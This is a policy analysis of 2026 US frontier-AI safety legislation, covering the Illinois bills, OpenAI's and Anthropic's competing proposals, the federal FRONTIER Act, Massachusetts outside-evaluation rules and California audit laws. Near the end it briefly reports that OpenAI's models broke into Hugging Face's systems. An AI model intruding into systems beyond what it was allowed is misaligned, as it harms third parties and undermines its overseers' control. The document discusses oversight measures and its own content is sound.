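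Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are not commonly held to a standard of intent or recklessness. Typically, she said, a company's state of mind does not matter. Under this rule, called strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it was careful. She added that proving intent would be very hard where AI was involved. PPC Land points out that no statute settles which standard applies to AI developers. SB 3444 would have ruled out both strict liability and negligence for these disasters before courts had settled the question.

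Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible." He told Munis that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. He also argued that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about such risks.

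Nuclear power is a possible precedent for special liability rules. US law created insurance pools, funded by nuclear companies, that pay once a plant's primary insurance runs out. The pools paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil objected that scientists know reasonably well which rules prevent nuclear disasters, but nobody knows this as well for AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would push insurers to estimate the risks realistically. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement, so victims who could not prove recklessness might have received nothing from the developer.

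By April 2026, California already required large developers to publish their safety plans. The argument that the bill's safe harbor would have rewarded companies for publishing them was therefore weaker than it might have been in 2024.

The bill's prospects were poor even before OpenAI changed its position. Wisor, of Secure AI, said 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, backed away from the safe harbor about a month before OpenAI did. On April 14, Politico reported that he thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping liability relief. He said Illinois had long held corporations responsible for negligence and would not treat the AI industry differently.

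### What SB 3261 would have required

Edly-Allen filed SB 3261 on February 3, the day before Cunningham filed SB 3444. By the end of the month, SB 3261 had seven co-sponsors, including Republican senator Sue Rezin (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Senators heard both bills on April 9 (Cutinello, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, 2026).

The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* covered frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It also covered companies with at least $25 million in revenue whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. ChatGPT's size would have put OpenAI in both groups.

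SB 3261 would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan covering much the same topics as the safety framework in SB 315. The plan would have had to be adequate to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if followed. The bill would also have banned companies from using or deploying a model that posed such a risk, even within the company. New York's 2025 bill had a similar ban, but only on releasing models.

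Anthropic's support for a bill with this ban is surprising. In 2024 it had objected to letting California sue over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and in 2025 Clark wanted state bills limited to transparency. Under SB 3261, the Illinois attorney general could have sued over a dangerous model before it caused harm, although the fine would have been at most $1 million per violation. Fernandez's statement to Munis concerned SB 3444 and did not explain why Anthropic accepted the ban. The company may have expected legislators to remove the ban.

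A chatbot provider's plan would have had to explain how the company assessed and reduced risks to children. The bill focused on chatbot behavior toward minors that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, self-harm or severe emotional distress. Providers would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general about a resulting death or physical injury, and members of the public could also have filed reports. Frontier developers would also have had 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger.

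SB 3261 would have let the attorney general seek up to $50,000 from a chatbot provider for each violation, such as failing to follow its plan or report an incident. Harm to a child was not itself a violation, and the bill gave families no new right to sue, so Munis goes too far in describing it as making developers liable for harm to children. Families would have had to rely on existing law, as at least seven already had in suits over children's suicides, according to Wisor's testimony. At the same hearing, Rezin presented a separate bill, SB 3368, meant to create liability for dangerous chatbot answers.

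SB 3261 did require audits. Each year a large frontier developer would have had to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" to check three things:

- whether the developer had followed its plan;
- whether any part of the plan was too unclear to check;
- whether its redactions were reasonable and any of its statements might be false or misleading.

The second check closely resembles one in the audit clause that California removed from SB 53 in 2025. This check would have exposed a promise to run a test only "where appropriate," which an auditor under SB 315 may have to accept. The attorney general could also have demanded the auditor's full report, and the duty would have started in 2027, a year earlier than under SB 315. SB 3261 was weaker in other respects, since it did not require developers to publish the audit report and did not prohibit financial ties between the auditor and the company.

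Anthropic's support for SB 3261 in April is better evidence that it was willing to accept audits than anything it said about California's or New York's laws. It does not show that Anthropic supported the bill because of the audit requirement.

### OpenAI's reversal

Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony in mid-May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer. She wrote that OpenAI had been "silent on the provision" in April and that "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework." By her account, OpenAI supported the rest of the bill and critics misread its silence.

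The published quotations from April are consistent with that. Niedermeyer talked about a patchwork of state rules and Radice about reducing risk. Several clauses in SB 3444 also served the goal of making rules consistent across governments by letting a developer rely on European rules, federal testing or another state's law. An OpenAI spokesperson told Politico in April that the company wanted a consistent framework with penalties similar to California's and New York's. SB 3444 had no such penalties, so OpenAI may already have wanted a different bill.

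There is stronger evidence against the account. Cutinello described SB 3444 in April as "an initiative of OpenAI," and Transformer attributes the same phrase to Cunningham, the bill's sponsor. If that description is right, OpenAI did more than testify for a bill it partly liked. The bill's overlap with Lehane's 2025 proposal to California also suggests that OpenAI helped write it, although nobody has published a draft showing who wrote the safe harbor.

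The safe harbor was also central to SB 3444, which required a safety protocol and transparency report only from developers seeking that protection. California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no such safe harbor, so SB 3444 was an odd choice for a company that supported it only to make state laws consistent.

OpenAI also had time to correct any misunderstanding. WIRED reported its support on April 9, and criticism of the safe harbor followed quickly. When Munis asked about the bill the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson talked about transparency and a national framework, and nothing in Munis's article suggests that the company rejected the safe harbor. Niedermeyer disavowed the safe harbor about a month later, the same week OpenAI endorsed SB 315.

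OpenAI may have supported the bill without thinking through the consequences of the safe harbor. A company following hundreds of state bills can make that mistake, but it is less likely with a bill the company initiated. Most plausibly, OpenAI wanted the safe harbor, or was at least content to have it, and gave it up when it proved unpopular and unlikely to pass.

Nathan Calvin, who runs state policy at the AI safety group Encode AI, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that OpenAI's work before Illinois had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard." He thought its support for SB 315 looked more like a "deliberate reset," perhaps after OpenAI realized that some of its tactics were not working. He had expected the company to push for an Illinois law without audits.

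Calvin's praise for OpenAI's new position carries some weight because he often criticizes the company, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. He told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken California's bills and had pressed Hochul to bring New York's law closer to California's. Lehane said OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the laws through the two governors, though he did not describe this as weakening them. Neither man mentions SB 3444 in the article.

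### What happened to the bills

SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline several times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after passing SB 315, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) shows that SB 3261 had not passed the Senate by May 15, when it also received a final extension to May 22. By then Edly-Allen had moved to SB 315.

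| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Only to qualify for the safe harbor | Required | Required |
| Annual audit | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on models that pose unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Child safety plans for chatbots | No | Yes | No |
| Protection from liability for catastrophes | Yes, unless intentional or reckless | No | No |
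| Maximum fine for a large frontier developer | None | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 315's audit has the same basic purpose as SB 3261's, but its wording is closer to the clause New York dropped in June 2025. Anthropic, which had supported SB 3261, got the audit without that bill's ban or child safety plans. SB 315 also lacks SB 3444's safe harbor, but it gave OpenAI a law much closer to California's than SB 3444 would have been.

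On May 13, Cunningham helped announce the Senate Democrats' package of AI bills, which included SB 315 (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*). After the Senate passed the package, he said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that Illinois could not "afford to wait for Washington to act."

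## What each company wants from the states and from Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer a federal law on frontier AI to a set of state laws, and want that law to include independent checks on developers. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants other states to copy the Illinois law, while Anthropic wants them to go beyond it. The companies also set different conditions for federal preemption of state law.

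### OpenAI's reverse federalism

A week after OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Lehane told Politico about reverse federalism, the company's plan for states to pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. He said OpenAI wanted "a bunch of the big states" to mirror one another and "de facto create a national standard." He counted California and New York as successes and named Illinois as the next target. He expected the three laws to serve as templates for other Democratic-led states, and suggested that Republican-led states might put more weight on children's safety.

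Lehane said a federal law would be better, but these three states were not waiting for one. In his view the question was never "whether regulations were going to happen or not. It was what kind." If he was right, opposing SB 315 would not have spared OpenAI from regulation in Illinois, and might have led to something stricter, such as SB 3261.

He modeled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy. Congress never passed a federal privacy law, but lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in states across the country. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations. SB 315 doesn't either. Lehane said AI was different because OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, which could help reverse growing public opposition to the technology. The privacy example also suggests that matching state laws can become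 a permanent substitute for a federal law.

In his July 15 post, Lehane listed three core elements that every state law should share:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments that the developer publishes;
- reports of serious safety incidents;
- independent audits.

He wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on these elements, although only Illinois requires an audit. A state that copied California's law exactly would now lack the audit requirement on his list.

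Lehane acknowledged that legislators often add other provisions to win votes. But he warned that without discipline, states would end up with "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would be hard to enforce and divert money from safety, especially at startups. The point about startups is weak for laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. He also did not say which additions would count as creep. For instance, he leaves whistleblower protections off his list for states, but in the same post he includes them among the duties a federal law should impose.

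He was clearer about testing, writing that states should not manage major national security risks or "conduct highly technical reviews" because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. Under this division, a state can require a check on whether a company kept its promises, but the federal government should assess how dangerous the model is. SB 315 fits this division almost exactly because it requires a compliance audit but no independent model evaluation. This probably made the Illinois audit easier for OpenAI to accept.

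### From the 2025 preemption request to the 2026 blueprint

In its March 2025 proposals for President Trump's AI action plan, OpenAI suggested that companies could voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, review their models. In return, the federal government could give them "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations" on frontier model security, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff."

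OpenAI also asked for relief from the 781 AI bills it said states had introduced that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), an opinion article sympathetic to the request. Many of those bills were unrelated to catastrophic risk. States would have given up a great deal in exchange for cooperation that a company could presumably end at any time.

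Congress did not take up the offer, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove preemption of state AI laws from a budget bill (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year and enacted almost 150. In August Lehane made a narrower request, asking California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own rules. By May 2026, Politico was describing reverse federalism as OpenAI's "backup strategy" for a stalled Congress.

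OpenAI made a new, much more demanding proposal to Congress on June 2, 2026, six days after the Illinois House passed SB 315. The proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require large developers to assess and reduce severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, secure unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. Developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with federal safety rules and their own frameworks.

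The proposal goes beyond the Illinois law by having the government test models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so many models might be released untested if CAISI were underfunded. Even if CAISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could release it, but would have to publish the finding and explain how it had responded.

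OpenAI also wants CAISI-certified organizations to make periodic technical assessments of frontier developers. An early priority would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI says that this may become the defining frontier safety problem of the coming decade and that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it.

With this framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." That would include the three state laws that OpenAI praises as the foundation for the federal framework. States could still legislate on subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. The blueprint does not address whether people could still bring ordinary negligence suits under state law. It says liability rules should not include "blanket safe harbors," which departs from the protections OpenAI sought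 in 2025 but would still allow narrower ones.

OpenAI has therefore consistently wanted federal law to preempt state frontier safety laws, but its offer in return has grown from voluntary cooperation to mandatory audits and testing.

### Anthropic's successive tightening

Anthropic has also long preferred a single federal standard, as Amodei repeated in a statement after California enacted SB 53. In the meantime, it backs successive state bills, each adding duties to those in the one before.

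Fernandez told WIRED in July 2026 that the 2025 laws, which focused on transparency, were "a really important start," but that policy had to keep up with AI systems. Anthropic no longer thinks it is enough for developers of the most powerful models to publish information and report on themselves. By this reasoning, any state law, including Illinois's, will become outdated as models improve.

OpenAI objects that states will create a patchwork if they keep adding duties. The extent of the problem depends on which duties they add. A developer that reports incidents within Illinois's 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline, so Illinois's rule raises the standard without making developers follow two different ones. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as companies did with Europe's privacy law. Lehane's warning is stronger when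 meeting one state's requirements doesn't satisfy another's. If one state required an audit of management and another required a different auditor to test the model, the developer would have to pay for both. Two states could also define the same test differently.

Fernandez also defended the $500 million revenue threshold, saying it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" it. WIRED reporter Maxwell Zeff replied that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral had each raised billions of dollars and could reach it soon. He thought Anthropic would do better to argue that any company able to build a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the risks are the same.

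Anthropic wants the federal government, rather than the states, to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, WIRED reports. Fernandez called it an evolving conversation. But three months earlier, Anthropic had backed SB 3261, whose ban on unreasonably risky models came close to giving Illinois that power.

The Trump administration had recently told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. It then wrote that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process.

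### Anthropic's terms for a federal law

Anthropic (2026) published its federal proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. It would cover only those with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The spending test could cover a well-funded startup that has no product, which answers part of Zeff's objection.

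Developers would publish a report at least every six months on the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would also regularly hire an independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator could use the company's most capable models, read the unredacted risk report and question the company. The evaluator would then publish its own assessment of the risks, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

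The government could stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator by rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random. Brundage and colleagues had raised the same problem with auditors, and SB 315 leaves it largely unsolved.

This proposal has no close counterpart to the Illinois audit. Developers would certify each year that they had complied with their own safety frameworks, and could face penalties for lying. The outside evaluator would focus on the models and their risks, with no specific duty to check whether a company had skipped a promised test. Anthropic would also give companies 15 days to report serious incidents, which is the period it asked California for in 2024 and five times as long as Illinois allows. The proposal is therefore stricter than SB 315 on testing but looser on audits and incident reporting, two duties Anthropic had just endorsed.

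Anthropic suggests several ways to block dangerous models without choosing one. An agency might be able to stop a developer from releasing more models if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluation was missing or inadequate. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Congress could limit this power by requiring the agency to go to court, or by letting it act only on listed violations rather than its own judgment of the risk.

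Anthropic argues that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework." The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company also wanted any preemption to be "surgical," covering only functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators. Courts would resolve doubts in the states' favor. People could still sue under state law, and compliance with federal rules would not protect a company from liability.

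Anthropic announced these terms on June 10, while Trump was urging Congress to supersede state AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bipartisan bill on the subject is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft in early June. It would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft required independent audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the draft built on Illinois' audit requirement and dramatically expanded it.

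On July 23 they introduced a revised version of the frontier safety provisions, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Trahan said the act would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on," according to her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of independent check. The first is an annual compliance audit, worded almost the same as the Illinois one. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The auditor would have access to personnel and systems as well as documents. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could prevent some of the vague promises that an Illinois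 auditor may have to accept.

The second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a government-licensed verification organization to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the sort of open-ended judgment that Amodei worried about in California's SB 1047. Licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, but developers would not.

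The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed by the secretary. Violations could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could use a different legal authority to restrict a model for the same reason. That might limit orders like the one Anthropic received, depending on the government's stated reason.

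Under the bill, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. Unlike the draft, the bill has no end date for preemption. It does not define "new," so a court might have to decide whether duties already in force are exempt. If they are not, the federal audit would replace the Illinois one. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal rules.

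The three areas do not clearly include a ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the one New York dropped. A state might therefore be able to forbid a release even though it could not require an audit, but a court could still find that the ban conflicted with the federal law in other ways. Such a ban would be less likely to survive under OpenAI's blueprint, which would preempt any state law aimed at the same risks.

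### How the bill compares with the companies' terms

Neither company appears to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act since its introduction. Eight days before the introduction, writing about the June draft, Lehane called the sponsors' proposals "a productive step forward" and many of their provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support." He added that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect.

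| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent compliance audit | Yes | No; developers certify their own compliance | Yes |
| Outside assessment of risk | CAISI tests models before release; certified assessors do periodic reviews | Independent evaluators | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers |
| Government power to stop a model | No | Yes, with several options | Yes, in emergencies |
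| Incident reporting deadline | Not stated | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preemption of state law | State laws on the same frontier safety risks | Only functions Congress takes over, and only if the federal law is strong enough | Transparency, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting |

The bill includes much of what OpenAI asked for, such as preemption and a national audit. It does not require government testing before release, and its emergency orders go further than the advisory role OpenAI proposed for CAISI.

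The FRONTIER Act probably does not meet Anthropic's condition for preemption. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fines do not rise with a company's revenue, as Anthropic wants. It also lacks whistleblower protections, an omission that *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes. Employees could presumably use the confidential channel through which the public could report incidents, but the bill would not stop their company from retaliating. Anthropic might still support the bill as a compromise, since it has backed state bills that fell short of its proposals.

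The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

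### What the next state should do

While Congress remains stalled, the companies disagree mainly about what the next state bill should require. Suppose Michigan wanted outside experts to test every new frontier model for its ability to help build biological weapons. Under Lehane's approach, Michigan should adopt the Illinois audit and leave the test to federal experts. Fernandez's argument would support the test, as long as Michigan did not also claim the power to block the model, because an outside check would replace the company's own report.

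If Congress later passed the FRONTIER Act, Michigan could probably no longer enforce its requirement, because the bill reserves outside evaluation for the federal government. OpenAI's blueprint would have the same effect. Anthropic would want Michigan to keep the requirement unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

SB 315 was compatible with both companies' approaches. It gave OpenAI the last of its three core elements and gave Anthropic a law stricter than California's or New York's. A dispute over a Massachusetts bill soon made the companies' disagreement public, although OpenAI asked California for stronger rules in September.

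## Massachusetts and California after the Illinois law

On July 24, 2026, less than three weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require large AI developers to have outsiders assess their models for catastrophic risk several times a year. Anthropic backed the proposal. OpenAI asked legislators to adopt the Illinois audit requirement instead. Three weeks later, OpenAI endorsed two California bills that would help create organizations to do this kind of assessment.

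### What the Massachusetts Senate passed

The AI rules are part of a much larger economic development bill. The Senate approved the $575.4 million borrowing package just after midnight, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the Illinois law does.

Senator Rush offered the amendment that contains the outside checks, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). Under it, a large frontier developer would have to:

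- publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models it has released and any more capable ones it uses internally;
- hire an auditor every year to check its compliance, under rules that mostly repeat the Illinois audit clause;
- have at least one independent evaluator assess its models at least every 120 days.

The evaluator could use the developer's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report and question the developer. It would assess each type of catastrophic risk, taking the developer's safeguards into account. It would also assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether this automation made other dangers worse or harder to monitor. A developer could divide the work among several evaluators with different specialties.

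Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on March 1 in which it rates its newest model as little help to anyone making a biological weapon. The developer has until March 31 to hire an evaluator. The evaluator gets around the model's safeguards and concludes that the developer has understated the risk. The evaluator delivers its findings on May 15, and by June 14 it must publish a version of them that states the disagreement. The developer must link to that version from its website.

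According to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026), the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development, so the company could still sell the model. An Illinois auditor, who has no duty to test models, might have found the same company fully compliant.

### Four months or six

Accounts of the proposal differ on whether the interval between evaluations is four months or six. The Senate's version sets it at four. The six-month interval comes from the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which Representative Cusack offered in the House. The House passed its $561 million version of the bill 148–2, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026), but that version contains no frontier AI rules, so neither chamber has passed the six-month interval. The two intervals are easy to confuse because the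 Senate's version also sets a 180-day deadline for risk reports.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts House amendment | Massachusetts Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Not in the bill the House passed | Passed by the Senate |
| Compliance audit | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from July 2027 | Yearly from January 2027 |
| Independent model evaluation | None | Every 180 days | Every 120 days |
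| Regular public risk report | None | Every 180 days | Every 180 days |
| Evaluators must assess automated AI research | No | No | Yes |
| One-year wait before an evaluator's staff can join the developer | No | Yes | No |

The Senate's schedules for risk reports and evaluations are poorly matched. A developer must hire an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, and can never go more than 120 days without an evaluation. If it published risk reports every 180 days, it would need an extra evaluation between reports, for a total of about four evaluations a year. It could reduce the total to three by publishing reports every 120 days. The House amendment avoided this problem by using 180 days for both.

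### Anthropic's support

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," Ryan reports. After the Senate vote, Fernandez wrote on X that the proposal "raises the bar on AI safety" while letting innovation continue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

The proposal closely follows the framework Anthropic published for Congress in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California staff analysis, quotes that framework at length. Anthropic wanted evaluators to review four things in a developer's risk report: whether it contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is, whether its redactions are appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagrees with its claims. The Senate text lists the same four items in the same order.

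Both documents also call for standards for evaluators, a possible licensing system, public or pooled funding, and help for new evaluation organizations. The House amendment adopted Anthropic's size test, which is based on AI revenue or research spending, and its preferred 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. No published account credits Anthropic with drafting either text, but the drafters evidently worked from its framework.

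The endorsement is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic will accept state laws containing much of what it asks Congress to enact. But because this duty was largely Anthropic's own idea, the endorsement is weaker evidence that the company would support any new duty a state added.

Anthropic had reached this position gradually. In March 2024 it wrote that the law would probably come to require some form of third-party testing, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today." In June 2026 Amodei argued that the dangers had arrived and that regulators should treat frontier models like airplanes, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. He wanted the tests to cover the same four risks as Anthropic's framework, and Massachusetts would require evaluators to cover all four.

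Anthropic also paid for a MassINC Polling Group poll, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), which surveyed 1,264 registered voters from June 23 to July 1 and had a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. The firm planned to release the results on July 20, four days before the Senate vote. In the poll, 75% of voters supported a proposed package of state AI rules and 13% opposed it. 70% wanted Massachusetts to lead on safety rules rather than wait for other states.

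The poll provides little evidence about support for outside evaluations, the duty that divided the two companies. Its published summary lists levels of support for nine requirements, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and fines, but none is an outside evaluation. The closest requirement, which 84% supported, is that companies check whether their systems could cause serious harm, but a company could do that with its own staff. Most of the nine requirements resemble duties that California and Illinois have already enacted and OpenAI says it supports.

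### The objections from OpenAI and Google

On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to Senator Barry Finegold and the legislators negotiating the final bill. It asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter item summarizing reporting by The Information. The letters warned that "fragmented oversight" around the country would be an "unhappy result," PYMNTS reports.

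Donnie Fowler, who heads US state policy at OpenAI, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the Massachusetts evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared.

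The text doesn't seem to support the warning about delay. The timing of evaluations would depend on the calendar and the developer's risk reports, and nothing in the Senate's evaluation section requires a developer to wait for one before releasing a model. A developer could release a cybersecurity model the day after finishing an evaluation and have outsiders examine it in the next round. Preparing for three or four evaluations a year would take staff time, which might delay other work. But OpenAI's own plan for Congress would probably delay releases more, because it calls for government testing before the most capable models are released.

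Fowler's comparison is also somewhat exaggerated. The developer could impose much the same security limits on evaluators as on an Illinois auditor, such as making them work on its premises. He is right that the evaluators' work would be much more intrusive than an Illinois audit. It would also fill the gap Wisor saw in the Illinois law, because the evaluators would examine the models themselves.

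Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so developers could not be sure what results to expect or whether they had complied. Opponents made a similar complaint about the Illinois audit, but it is stronger in Massachusetts, where an evaluator would have to judge how dangerous a model is and two competent evaluators could disagree.

The Senate bill partly addresses this by requiring the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications and explore licensing evaluators. The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on how rigorous their analysis is and how often they find real problems. But the standards are not due until a year after the law takes effect. Evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Some companies would probably have to hire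 evaluators before the state had decided who was qualified. A later start, such as the July 2027 date in the House amendment, would have reduced that problem.

Evaluators would also depend on developers for payment unless the state arranged other funding. The bill bars payments tied to the result and requires evaluators to tell the attorney general about other recent work for the same developer. A developer could still replace a critical evaluator with a more lenient one, though the attorney general's ratings might make that embarrassing.

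### The bill's fate

The two chambers appointed six negotiators on July 30 to reconcile their versions of the economic development bill. Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of them. Wisor told The Information that supporters had sent the negotiators a letter, and the advocacy group Encode also backs the provisions. Governor Maura Healey, who has been trying to attract AI companies to the state, left the AI rules out of her original proposal. She and the House would have to accept the rules.

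By early December the legislature had not passed a final bill. In mid-November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted that legislators would finish all 13 bills then in negotiation, according to Lisinski's *Lower your expectations* (2026). Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that the economic development bill was still unfinished on December 3, when one of its House negotiators said some of the remaining bills might fail and one of its Senate negotiators was optimistic. The bill will expire if the legislature does not pass it by January 5, 2027. The negotiators could save it by dropping the AI rules, which may be easier because the House has never voted for them.

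### OpenAI's August request in California

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, two days after its second letter to Massachusetts. The request came a month after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. It also wanted developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organization whose systems their models had broken into.

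These duties would be substantial. OpenAI said its stronger controls had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," though Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes an AI executive who thought such rules could hold back smaller rivals. But the request came only ten days before the legislative session ended, leaving little time to turn it into law.

OpenAI was also asking California to add duties that the Illinois law lacks, such as requiring developers to notify any organization their models hack. This weakens Fowler's argument about inconsistency, because OpenAI told Massachusetts in the same week that departing from the Illinois law would cause confusion. OpenAI did not ask California to require independent model evaluation.

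### SB 813 and AB 1405

On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Two of the bills concern outside checks on AI. The others are SB 1119, which would require independent audits and other protections for children using companion chatbots, and AB 1864, which would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for biological threats.

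SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent verification organizations to assess AI systems and models. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The version that Assembly staff analyzed in July would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, the final law puts the Government Operations Agency in charge and has it convene working groups. The office describes the system as voluntary.

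AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. It requires the same agency to set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, before the ban starts. The ban may not apply to later Illinois audits either, because the law defines a covered audit as one concerning compliance with "state law," which may mean only California's.

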